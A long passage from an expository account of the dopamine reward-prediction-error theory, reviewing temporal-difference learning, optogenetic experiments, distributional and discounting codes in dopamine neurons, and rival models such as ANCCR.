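Even so, the behaviour of dogs and rabbits did not show where such an error would appear, or whether an electrode could detect it. Most of the neurons in two small areas turned out to fire more for positive errors and less for negative ones, and their axons reached many of the places where learning would need the signal. The brain might have spread the calculation over millions of cells, with no single group carrying the result, or used one group of neurons for good surprises and another for bad ones.

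The theorists also knew about the recordings when they built their model of dopamine. Montague and colleagues wrote that the monkey data were one of the main constraints on their choice of learning rule. They used one unit per time step because a simpler representation could not have reproduced the timing of the dip. The three patterns therefore show that the theory can fit the data, but they are not successful predictions. Montague later said, "Somehow we tripped and guessed a basically correct setting". Later experiments were better tests, and the first, which delivered juice early or late, gave a mixed result.

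The anatomical argument is also weaker than the mathematical one. To calculate the error, dopamine neurons would need information about reward and about how the prediction changes from one moment to the next. The model assumes that they receive this change already calculated. Dopamine neurons receive input from many regions, but in 1997 nobody had shown that any of it carried such a signal.

### How the two fields came together

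Neuroscientists could test the equations in the 1996 and 1997 articles against the firing of single cells. David Badre, a neuroscientist at Brown University, told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that the articles helped inspire a generation of research on reinforcement learning in the brain. Montague gave part of the credit to brain imaging, which allowed researchers to look for prediction errors in healthy people, and to the growing acceptance of computational models. Barto wrote in 2019 that nearly all neuroscientists accepted that bursts of dopamine activity convey reward prediction errors. He wrote more cautiously that these errors "might be" temporal-difference errors.

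Dayan co-wrote both the main proof about Q-learning and the main statement of the dopamine theory, so he was unusually well placed to connect the fields. But the error in the 1997 dopamine model compares the values of successive situations, as in the critic of an actor–critic program. It uses no separate values for actions and takes no maximum over them, so its match with dopamine was not evidence that brains use Q-learning. In *Peter Dayan*, a short professional biography, Dayan describes decision-making as one of the few areas with "a seamless integration of theory and experiments". In 2017 he, Schultz and the neuroscientist Ray Dolan shared the Brain Prize for their work on reward.

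The fields also gained a shared meeting in 2013, when Princeton University hosted the first Multidisciplinary Conference on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making. In opening remarks, Barto recalled his early fear that he was only reinventing the wheel, and urged the mostly young audience not to let such fears stop them. He added that anyone who did reinvent the wheel should call it a wheel, so that its connection with earlier work remained visible.

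Researchers have continued to take ideas for dopamine experiments from computer science. Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts the average reward, but in the late 2010s computer scientists improved their game-playing programs with *distributional* methods, which learn the range of possible rewards. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020), in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, describe how DeepMind researchers and a Harvard laboratory looked for distributional learning in mice that received unpredictable amounts of water. For each dopamine neuron, they found the amount that left its firing unchanged, which should be the amount the neuron encodes as its prediction. These amounts differed between neurons by more than chance would explain. As the distributional theory implies, the neurons with higher predictions also responded relatively strongly to larger-than-predicted rewards.

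Dabney and Kurth-Nelson concluded that the finding gave them more confidence that "AI research is on the right track", since the brain already used the algorithm. This argument is partly circular for temporal-difference learning, because the method came from studies of animals. It is stronger for the distributional version, which computer scientists had adopted because it worked well in machines.

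## Does dopamine cause learning in the way the theory says?

The monkey recordings of the 1990s showed that dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like a temporal-difference error. According to the dopamine theory, this firing also makes animals learn, and the brain calculates the error by comparing successive predictions, not just by comparing each reward with what the animal expected. Experimenters have to change the firing, rather than only record it, to show that it causes learning. Even then, the result may not show how the brain calculates the error.

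### Dopamine and blocking

In the early recordings, every cue that came to excite the neurons had preceded juice many times. The neurons might therefore have learned to respond to any cue that regularly came with juice, whether or not the juice was a surprise. In *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) used Kamin's blocking design with two monkeys to test whether the juice had to be a surprise.

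The monkeys first learned that picture A meant juice and picture B meant nothing. The experimenters then showed A together with a new picture, X, and B together with another, Y, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y preceded juice equally often, but only the juice after B and Y came as a surprise. When each new picture later appeared alone, the monkeys typically licked for about a third of a second after Y and not at all after X. Their eye movements showed that they had looked at both pictures.

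The researchers recorded from 85 dopamine neurons during this test.

| Picture that excited the neuron | Number of neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Y only | 39 |
| Both X and Y | 16 |
| X only | 0 |
| Neither | 30 |

Of the 16 neurons that responded to both pictures, 13 had already responded to B before any juice had followed it, so those 13 may not have distinguished between the pictures.

The firing at the time of the juice fitted the theory too. Early in the second stage, juice excited 19 of 38 neurons after B and Y, but only 9 after A and X. In the final test, when no juice came, 30 of the 85 neurons fired less than usual after Y, but only one did after X. Some theories of learning hold that any surprise, good or bad, makes an animal pay more attention to a cue. If the neurons were signalling surprise of either kind, they should have fired more when expected juice failed to arrive, but they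 fired less.

Waelti and colleagues tested only neurons that responded to unexpected juice, about 75 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they found. Within that group, responses closely matched a prediction error. But this match doesn't show whether the dopamine bursts caused the monkeys to learn about Y or merely reflected learning driven by another part of the brain.

### Stimulating dopamine neurons with light

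Drugs that block dopamine cannot show whether a single burst causes learning, because they act for far longer than the burst. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review of later experiments, describes the earlier evidence as largely, if not entirely, correlational. The later experiments went beyond correlation by using *optogenetics*, a technique for controlling chosen neurons with light.

The method relies on rats or mice with an extra gene that makes a protein called Cre only in cells that can produce dopamine. The experimenter injects the midbrain with a harmless virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein. Cells need Cre to switch that gene on, so only the dopamine neurons become sensitive to light. Pulses of light through an implanted optical fibre then make these neurons fire within milliseconds. With a different protein, light silences them instead.

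Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used this method to undo blocking. Their rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water. Then, for four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound, and the rats got the same sugar water. Since the sound already predicted the sugar, the rats should have learned little about the lamp. But whenever a rat in the main group received sugar, the researchers stimulated its dopamine neurons for one second, imitating the burst a surprising reward would cause.

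A day later, with the laser off, these rats spent more time at the sugar port when the lamp flashed than two control groups did. One group had received the same laser light but lacked the Cre gene, and the other had been stimulated between trials. The difference was clear on the first of three test trials but was only a trend when averaged over all three (p = 0.055), so the result is less solid than its fame suggests.

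The same laboratory also tested what happens when reward disappears. According to the theory, the dip in firing when an expected reward is missing teaches the animal to stop responding. Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with plain water, or with nothing, and stimulated the neurons when the sugar was due. The stimulated rats gave up more slowly than the control rats, and some of the difference remained the next day without stimulation. They still responded less than before the change, possibly because the stimulation did not fully cancel the dip. The experiments used 115 rats.

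Testing the rats on a later day with the laser off was important because dopamine may also affect how vigorously an animal behaves at the time. In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) argue that this effect, rather than learning, accounts for dopamine activity in such tasks. An effect that outlasts the stimulation by a day is hard to explain as a change in vigour during the stimulation.

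Silencing the neurons should have the opposite effect to stimulating them. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, review an experiment by Chang and colleagues, who taught rats that each of two cues meant three food pellets. They then presented the cues together and gave six pellets, exactly what the rats should have expected, but silenced the dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three. The rats later responded less to one of the cues, as if they had been disappointed. (Reminder trials had protected the other cue.)

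The timing of dopamine firing also matters. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, a 2020 study of mice choosing between left and right, researchers altered dopamine firing either when the mice saw a picture or when they learned the outcome. Only the change at the outcome affected later choices. A signal that trains future behaviour explains this better than one that directs the current choice.

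### A prediction error or a better reward?

Steinberg's result has another possible explanation. Rats will work to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, so the stimulation might have made the sugar more rewarding. Kamin had undone blocking by making the shock stronger, and a better reward should do the same. The rats would then have learned from a real prediction error that their brains calculated in some other way.

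Steinberg and colleagues checked this with two flavours of sugar water that rats liked equally. They stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of the flavours, and afterwards the rats still liked both equally. A result in monkeys looks different. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016), two cues predicted the same drink, but dopamine stimulation accompanied the drink after only one of them, and the monkeys chose that cue more often. Either account can explain this, because an artificial prediction error at the time of the drink would also raise the learned value of the cue before it.

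Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, designed an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. They stimulated dopamine neurons when they gave the food in both stages of blocking, first when cue A was presented alone and then when it was presented with a new cue, X.

Suppose the food is worth 1 and the stimulation counts as an extra reward of 0.5. By the end of the first stage, A predicts 1.5. The reward in the second stage is also 1.5, so there is no error and the rats should learn nothing about X. But if the stimulation instead produces an error of 0.5 regardless of what the rat expects, the error will recur in the second stage and the rats should learn about X.

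The rats that received stimulation with A's food in both stages did learn about X. They went to the food port about as much for X as for an unblocked control cue, while X stayed blocked in the other three groups of the 36-rat experiment. In one of those three groups, the researchers stimulated the neurons during the food that followed the control cue. These rats responded to that cue no more than other rats did, so the stimulation didn't seem to make the food better.

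The argument depends on the light overriding the brain's own calculation. If the light only added 0.5 to the error the brain had calculated, A's value would still rise to 1.5. At that point the brain's own error would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, cancelling the light's effect, so X should stay blocked on either account. The result therefore counts against stimulation acting as an ordinary extra reward, but it also requires that expectation cannot cancel much of the light's effect.

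*Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025), a commentary in *Current Biology*, describes a new study that also concluded that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, and not simply by changing how much the animal thinks the reward is worth.

What the animals learn from that error is less clear. In the original theory, a burst of dopamine raises the value of the preceding cue and carries no information about what the cue predicts. Keiflin and colleagues (2019) found that stimulation also helped rats learn *which* reward was coming. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which cues followed by stimulation gained no value. Instead, the rats connected the cues with whatever came next, even another cue with no value. Dopamine could still carry an error in such cases, but the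 error would help build a model of the world as well as, or instead of, a table of values.

### Does the brain compare successive predictions?

Dopamine stimulation at the time of the food mimics the reward prediction error in any theory that has one, including the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Temporal-difference learning also requires an error whenever the prediction changes, so that value can pass back from each situation to the one before. Krausz and colleagues called the evidence that value passes back along sequences in this way "sparse at best".

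One approach is to test the dopamine burst at the cue, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot explain. That burst might be a temporal-difference error, or it might carry the prediction of reward. In *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) first taught rats that cue A meant food, then trained them with A followed by cue X and then food. In this second stage, they used light to silence dopamine neurons as A began. If the burst carried the prediction, silencing it should have made the food surprising again and allowed the rats to learn about X. Learning about X stayed blocked, which suggests that the prediction was held elsewhere and survived. Starkweather and Uchida find the design compelling, but they point out that a value signal might have recovered as soon as the light went off.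 Maes and colleagues also did not record the neurons to check what the light did to them.

Starkweather and Uchida also describe evidence that the predictions depend on an animal's guess about its situation. In one task, reward always came between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds after a cue. In another, the range of times was the same, but reward came on only 90% of trials. The longer an animal waits in the second task, the more likely it is that no reward is coming, so a late reward should be more surprising. The latest rewards produced the largest bursts in that task but not in the first. A similar inference may explain why the neurons do not dip at the usual time when juice has come early, because the animal concludes that the trial is over.

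None of this showed where the brain makes the comparison, which the 1997 model had taken for granted. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for this comparison in the connections between dopamine neurons and the striatum. The study, from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, used 74 mice.

Water affects many parts of the brain, so the researchers first removed it from the task. After one odour, they usually stimulated the ends of dopamine neurons in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. After a second odour, they gave no stimulation. They matched the stimulation to each mouse's dopamine response to a drop of water. Over days of training, five mice developed the familiar pattern, in which dopamine rose at the first odour, dipped when the expected stimulation failed to come, and rose less for expected than for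 unexpected stimulation. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein did not show this pattern.

These learned responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water. This may be because the stimulation reached only a small area on one side of the brain, or because something that normally accompanies a real reward was missing. The small dip makes the assumption behind Usypchuk's experiment more plausible, since an expectation this weak could cancel very little of the light's effect.

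The odour also came to excite *D1 neurons*, striatal cells that carry one of the two main types of dopamine receptor. They stayed more active throughout the wait and did not respond to the stimulation, much as expected of cells that encode a prediction. D2 neurons, which carry the other main type, did not change in this way.

Campbell and colleagues then stimulated D1 neurons directly in mice without the odour training. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when the stimulation began and fired slightly below their background rate while it continued. When it ended, their firing dropped sharply. D1 activity seems to excite dopamine neurons quickly and then inhibit them after a delay. A dopamine neuron's firing therefore reflects the latest D1 activity minus the activity from shortly before.

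This is close to the temporal-difference error. When there is no reward, the error is the discount factor times the new prediction, minus the old prediction. In the following example, D1 activity stands for the prediction and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Moment | New prediction | Old prediction | Error | Observed firing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulation begins | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Burst |
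| Stimulation continues | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | Slightly below background |
| Stimulation ends | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

A circuit that measured only change would return to its background rate in the second row. The dopamine neurons stayed below that rate, and fell further below it when the stimulation was stronger, as the equation predicts. With the prediction at 2, for example, the error would be −0.2. Gradually increasing or decreasing the stimulation also produced the expected responses. A model with a single temporal-difference step predicted the dopamine release well, and adding more steps did not improve the model.

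The circuit can evidently produce this pattern without reward training. D1 neurons are an odd source for a burst, though, because they inhibit the cells they connect to. They probably excite dopamine neurons indirectly, by inhibiting other cells that normally suppress dopamine neurons. Campbell and colleagues have not identified those other cells.

To see whether the region matters for real rewards, they trained mice with water and then temporarily silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug. The response to the odour shrank and the response to expected water grew, but the response to unexpected water did not change. This is what should happen if the drug removes part of the prediction.

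Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, asked other neuroscientists about the results. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton thought they strengthened the theory, but said it was still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value and how different regions use the error. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed a rival theory called ANCCR in which dopamine helps animals identify causes, said that his theory also involves a difference in value and that the study does not rule it out.

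Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham noted that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have been involved. Facial movements were also the only behavioural evidence of learning, and some mice showed the change in dopamine without a detectable change in movement. Costa wanted to see whether the stimulation would alter choices. Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) have trained mice that adapt their choices to obtain dopamine stimulation, but this does not show that the D1 circuit is sufficient for such learning. Uchida told Mesa that his group does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference learning, or even on dopamine.

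### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In the original theory, dopamine neurons all broadcast one error, based on one prediction. Two extensions from machine learning suggest that the neurons differ in useful ways. The first is distributional learning. In the experiment that Dabney and Kurth-Nelson describe, mice received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, and the responses of different neurons seemed to reflect different predictions of the amount.

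The algorithm explains this by letting some predictors learn more from positive errors, when the reward is larger than predicted, and others more from negative errors. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A predictor that learns equally from both kinds of error settles at 5. One that learns three times as fast from positive errors settles at 7.5, where fast learning from errors of +2.5 balances slow learning from errors of −7.5. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. If the reward were always 5, all three would settle at 5. The brain can therefore tell from the spread of predictions whether a reward is reliable, which it cannot tell from the average alone.

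Neurons' reward predictions could differ for many reasons, so the link between high predictions and strong responses to positive errors is more specific evidence for the algorithm. The researchers also used the firing rates to reconstruct the range of rewards in the task, and the reconstruction closely matched the actual range. But this method assumed that the neurons signal distributional errors. Under that assumption, the result shows that the information is available, but it doesn't show that the mouse uses it.

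Dabney and Kurth-Nelson leave open how the rest of the brain uses these neurons' signals. If other cells do learn the range of rewards from dopamine, some of them should respond differently to a cue for a guaranteed reward of 5 than to a cue for an equal chance of 0 or 10, even though both average 5.

### Patient and impatient neurons

The other extension concerns the discount factor, which Campbell and colleagues estimated from the balance between the early excitation and the later inhibition. Their estimate was about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for roughly half as much as an immediate one. At that rate a reward ten seconds away would count for less than 0.2% as much, and an animal with no other discount factor would have little reason to wait for it.

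Paul Masset, Alexandre Pouget, Uchida and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice discount future reward at different rates, according to the abstract of their 2025 *Nature* paper, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive*. The mice did two tasks, and a neuron that discounted steeply in one tended to do so in the other, so the rate seems to be a property of the cell rather than the task.

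Neurons with different discount factors give the brain information about when a reward will arrive. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 two seconds away and a reward of 0.9 one second away both have a value of 0.81, so the response of a single neuron with that factor can't distinguish them. With a factor of 0.5, the values are 0.25 and 0.45, so the responses of the two neurons together can distinguish the larger, later reward from the smaller, earlier one.

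A mixture may also explain why people and animals discount the first stretch of waiting more heavily than later ones. A single discount factor reduces a reward's value by the same proportion every second. But if a brain averaged the values from the two neurons above, the first second of delay would reduce the value by 30% and the tenth by only about 10%.

Masset and colleagues inferred the rates from the firing of neurons, so the link to choice is still a hypothesis. Estimates of the typical rate also vary. Masset's recordings gave 0.56 and Campbell and colleagues' estimate is close to that, but Sousa and colleagues arrived at about 0.9. Campbell and colleagues propose that each neuron's rate depends on its own balance of excitation and inhibition. To test the idea, researchers would need to measure this balance in animals choosing between earlier and later rewards, and find out whether it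 predicts how long each animal will wait.

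## Do rival theories explain dopamine better?

Stimulating dopamine neurons makes animals learn, and the circuit that Campbell and colleagues studied can calculate something very close to a temporal-difference (TD) error. But since 2022, several laboratories have argued that dopamine carries a different signal, which resembles a TD error only in the simple tasks that most experiments use. TD theorists usually reply that the critics have refuted only one crude version of the theory.

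### Looking back for causes

Vijay Namboodiri of the University of California, San Francisco, describes an alternative to TD learning in The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*. A TD learner makes predictions at every moment, whereas Namboodiri's learner waits until something important happens and then searches its memory for the cause. Namboodiri gives the example of someone who feels sick soon after eating at a new restaurant. They will probably think back, blame the restaurant and avoid it in future.

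*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a model called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". The model works in four steps.

1. The animal keeps a fading memory of recent events.
2. When a reward arrives, the animal checks which cues are still in memory. A cue that is there more often than at an average moment may be a cause of the reward.
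3. The animal turns this backward-looking link into a forecast with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for reversing a conditional probability.
4. If the link between cue and reward is strong enough, the cue becomes a meaningful event too, and the animal starts looking for *its* causes.

For the third step, suppose that in one hour a tone sounds 20 times and juice comes 10 times, always just after a tone. Given that juice has come, the chance that a tone came just before it is 1. Multiply this by the ratio of rewards to tones, 10/20, and the result is 0.5, the chance that a tone will be followed by juice. In ANCCR, dopamine signals how meaningful the present event is, minus whatever the animal can already explain by other causes.

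The model reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking, over-expectation and larger responses to larger rewards. Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for situations in which the two theories make different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice and ran 11 tests.

| Test | Standard TD model | ANCCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Sugar water comes at random times | Response shrinks with experience | Response grows |
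| 2. The wait since the last drop is longer | Smaller response | Larger response |
| 3. A mouse learns that a tone means sugar | Dopamine response and licking develop together | Dopamine response comes well before licking |
| 4. The sugar moves from 3 to 9 seconds after the tone | Response to the tone shrinks | Little change |
| 5. The old time passes without sugar | Dip | No dip |
| 6. The sugar stops coming | Response to the tone disappears with the licking | Response outlasts the licking |
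| 7. Extra sugar comes between trials | Response to the tone stays the same | Response falls quickly |
| 8. A second tone sounds before the first tone's sugar arrives | Dip | Small burst |
| 9. Training continues over many trials | Burst moves gradually from sugar to tone | Burst grows at the tone without moving |
| 10. Two cues in a row come before sugar | Response to the second cue grows first | Both grow together at first |
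| 11. Light silences dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar | No learning, and a dip at the first cue | Slower learning, and a burst at the first cue |

In every test, the results fitted ANCCR better. The results of the first test are especially hard to explain with TD theory. Mice that had never taken part in an experiment got drops of sugar water at unpredictable times, about every 12 seconds. Under TD theory, the error should have been largest for the first drops, which were the most surprising, but the dopamine response grew over time in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were not just slowly discovering that sugar is good.

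Some of the other tests are weaker evidence. The two laboratories disagree about the facts in the ninth, since Amo, Uchida and colleagues reported in 2022 seeing the burst move gradually backwards, as TD theory predicts. The TD prediction in the seventh depends on the assumption that the animal learns nothing about the time between trials. The sixth exposes a known weakness, since Balkenius and Morén had already complained that the TD model keeps no record of an association once the animal has stopped responding. Joe Paton of the Champalimaud Neuroscience Programme said in The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* that his group had run the same tests and could explain most of the data with prediction-error models, though it had not yet published the work.

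Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory carried out the circuit study, replied at greater length in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* He pointed out that TD learning works backwards too, because an error at the time of reward changes the values of earlier states. He thought the main difference was what the two models learn and when. A TD learner updates values at every moment, while ANCCR learns mostly when events already identified as important occur.

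Uchida also argued that ANCCR has trouble explaining some well-established results. For example, if one cue means a 90% chance of reward and another means 10%, dopamine dips further when no reward follows the first cue. A prediction error gives this result directly (0 − 0.9 against 0 − 0.1), but ANCCR needs extra assumptions to produce it.

### Announced and unannounced rewards

Uchida's group then looked more closely at what happens when extra rewards come between trials. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught thirsty mice that odour A led to water 75% of the time and odour B never did. On another 40% of trials, nothing happened.

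The researchers then added water to most of these empty trials. One group received it without warning, and another received it after a new odour, C. Both groups got the same amount of extra water. Odour A still led to water 75% of the time in both groups, but it now came before half of the rewards instead of all of them.

Mice that got the unannounced water licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to the odour fell sharply. In the other group, licking did not change and the dopamine response fell only slightly. Both groups had drunk the same amount, so the difference was not due to thirst.

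TD theory can explain this through the value of the moment before the odour. The response to a cue depends on how much the prediction rises when the cue appears, so it shrinks if the animal was already expecting something good. An unannounced reward can arrive at any moment, which makes waiting more valuable. An announced reward adds less value to the wait, because it comes only a few seconds after the mouse smells odour C.

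A simplified calculation gives the right pattern. Suppose water is worth 1, the delay between odour and water halves its value, and the wait for the next trial halves it again. Odour A is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. It comes on 40% of trials, so the prediction before any odour is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.075. Unannounced water adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15 to this prediction, and announced water adds half as much.

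| Extra water | Prediction before odour A | Prediction at odour A | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| Unannounced | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.15 |
| Announced by odour C | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.225 |

The 1997 model could not produce this result, because its row of timing units started at the cue and represented nothing between trials. Qian and colleagues added two states for that period. Just after a trial, the mouse is in a "wait" state. As time passes, it becomes more confident that it has moved into a second state, in which the next trial is about to start.

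The researchers also checked this addition against other behaviour. Odour B signals that nothing will happen for several seconds. In the group with unannounced water, mice stopped licking after odour B and then gradually started again, as they would if their expectation grew during the wait. A model with a single unchanging state for the whole gap did not predict this.

ANCCR could not reproduce the difference between the groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and all of them gave the wrong response to odour A. They argue that no other settings would help, because ANCCR compares how often odour A precedes reward with how often the odour occurs on average, and both numbers were nearly the same in the two groups.

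The licking is harder for TD theory to explain than the dopamine. The value of odour A stayed at 0.375, so if mice licked in proportion to that value, they should have licked as much as before. Qian and colleagues suggest that the dopamine burst itself may partly drive the licking. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026), from the same group of theorists, makes this a general claim. The claim brings TD theory closer to critics such as Bakhurin and colleagues, who think dopamine affects how vigorously an animal behaves in the moment.

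### The time between rewards

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that more practice in the same amount of time does not always produce more learning in mice, contrary to what most learning models assume. Namboodiri's laboratory played a short tone just over a second before each drop of sugar water and varied only the time between trials. The researchers counted how many trials it took before the mice began to lick when the tone played. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

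| Time between trials | Average trials needed | Approximate training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When rewards came between 30 seconds and 10 minutes apart, mice needed about an hour and a half of training to learn, regardless of the number of trials. The amount they learned from each reward was therefore proportional to the time since the last one. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same rule, emerging after about 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 10-minute group. The rule failed when rewards were an hour apart, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

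Psychologists have long known that spaced practice works better than cramming, but such an exact trade-off was unexpected. Burke and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned slowly, so having fewer trials per day did not explain the advantage of spacing. They also learned slowly if they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes each day. Unrewarded tones during the 10-minute gaps did not slow learning, and unannounced drops of chocolate milk slowed it only a little. The time between rewards of the same kind mattered most.

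In one experiment, the researchers kept the tones 60 seconds apart but left out half the rewards. The mice that learned needed only 45 rewards, compared with 94 when every tone was rewarded, so they needed about the same number of tones. The Rescorla–Wagner rule implies that they should have needed more tones, because each tone without sugar undoes some of the learning. When only one tone in ten led to sugar, a dopamine response to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four that mice with 10-minute gaps needed. But leaving out half the rewards did affect behaviour. Two of ten mice never learned to lick at the tone, and the others ended up licking less than half as much as mice that always got sugar.

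ANCCR predicts this rule because it learns about causes only when a reward arrives. For Bayes' rule to work, the animal must measure the link between tone and reward over the same period as the overall rates of tones and rewards. If that period is an hour, each reward should count for about a sixtieth of the total when rewards come every minute, and a sixth, ten times as much, when they come every ten minutes. Dolan (2026) reports in *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* that Namboodiri had expected the first of these experiments to prove his own model wrong.

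In TD theory, the modeller chooses the learning rate, and nothing in the theory ties it to the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues tested a TD model in which the gap between trials can gain value. Longer gaps made each trial more effective, but not enough to keep the total training time constant. When they made the learning rate proportional to the gap, the model roughly fitted the behaviour but still predicted the wrong final size for the dopamine response. They consider this scaling arbitrary, since a TD learner updates its values at every moment and not just at rewards.

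TD theorists do not seem to have published a direct reply. Qian and colleagues had already acknowledged that TD models with fixed settings lack this sensitivity to timescale, and suggested that more flexible settings might improve them. Alternatively, a mouse's brain may replay each trial during a long gap, so that one real trial provides many imagined ones. Burke and colleagues doubt this, because the unrewarded tones should have competed for replay and slowed learning. They add that if the brain mostly replays rewarded experiences, replay could be how it looks back for causes.

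The results are also a problem for theories based on information about timing, like the one Gallistel favours. These theories can explain the effect of longer gaps when every tone brings sugar, but Burke and colleagues say they also predict that leaving out some rewards will not change how many rewards an animal needs before it learns.

### Dopamine that rises on the way to a reward

A third challenge comes from a 2013 report by Howe and colleagues that dopamine in the striatum rises steadily as an animal moves towards a reward it fully expects. Such *ramps* can persist long after the animal has mastered the task.

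This looks more like value than like error. Suppose an animal passes through four positions and gets a reward of 1 on leaving the last, with a discount factor of 0.9. After learning, the positions have values of about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The value rises on the way to the reward, but the TD error at every step is zero because each value is exactly 0.9 times the next. Namboodiri explains in The Transmitter that the errors cannot form a lasting ramp in the original theory either. A positive error near the goal would raise the values of earlier positions on the next run, which would remove the error.

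Uchida's group tested whether the dopamine ramp signals value or prediction error by "teleporting" mice in a virtual corridor. If dopamine signalled value, a sudden jump towards the reward should raise it to a higher level, where it would stay. If it signalled an error, the jump should cause a brief burst. They saw brief bursts after forward jumps and brief dips after backward ones. Larger jumps caused larger bursts, and dopamine rose more steeply when the scene moved faster. This is strong evidence that the ramp reflects changes in value rather than value itself. Jeong and colleagues say that ANCCR can reproduce these results too, but Uchida writes in The Transmitter that his group ran their code and got signals that did not match the experiment.

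TD theorists still have to explain why the errors do not disappear with practice. Samuel Gershman showed in 2014 that errors will rise if the animal's estimate of value curves upwards steeply enough near the goal. If the values are 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, the differences between them are 3, 5 and 7. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call this a straightforward adjustment to the classical model. But something has to keep the estimates curved, because ordinary learning would eliminate the errors. A later version relies on the animal's uncertainty about where it is and a correction for the resulting bias. Namboodiri objects that this breaks the simple link between error and learning that made the original theory attractive.

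Priestley and Akam offered another explanation in 2026. They suggest that an animal has two estimates of value. One is the usual stored value, which it learns slowly from TD errors. The other comes from a model of the world: once the animal knows where the food is, it can work out how good each position must be from its distance to the food. The dopamine error then becomes

δ = r + γV(next, both estimates combined) − V(now, stored estimate only)

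The target is the better, combined estimate, and the error is the amount by which the stored value falls short of it. Early in training, the four stored values are still zero, but the animal may already have worked out the correct ones. If it gives the two estimates equal weight, its combined values are half the correct ones, and the errors ramp up from 0.36 to 0.41 to 0.45 on the way to the last position. The ramp flattens to zero as the stored values catch up.

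The model therefore predicts that ramps should appear quickly in a new place and fade very slowly with practice. Guru and colleagues had reported this pattern in mice running along a track, and the ramps returned when the rewards changed places. Krausz and colleagues had found that finding food at a goal makes the next ramp towards it steeper, even if the animal takes a different route. An animal with a map could use this information that quickly, but a slow TD system could not. In simulations, stored values also became accurate faster with this error than with the ordinary one, which is a reason for a brain to use it. However, Priestley and Akam built the model to fit results they already knew, and they do not settle how the brain works out values from its map or how much weight it gives them.

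Namboodiri's group has found a pattern that a distance-based model does not obviously explain. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), Floeder and colleagues report that mice running down a virtual hallway had dopamine ramps only when the time between runs was short. In ANCCR, frequent rewards shorten the animal's memory, so the start of the hallway has largely faded by the time the reward comes, and only the last part seems closely connected with it. When rewards are rare, memory lasts longer and the start of the hallway gets the credit, so dopamine should jump there. The mice did show a larger response at the start when the time between runs was long.

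### Dopamine as a learning rate

Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington of the Janelia Research Campus question whether animals in these tasks need to learn values. In *policy learning*, a learner adjusts its actions directly, becoming more likely to repeat whatever worked, as Thorndike's law of effect describes. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* that dopamine determines the size of each adjustment.

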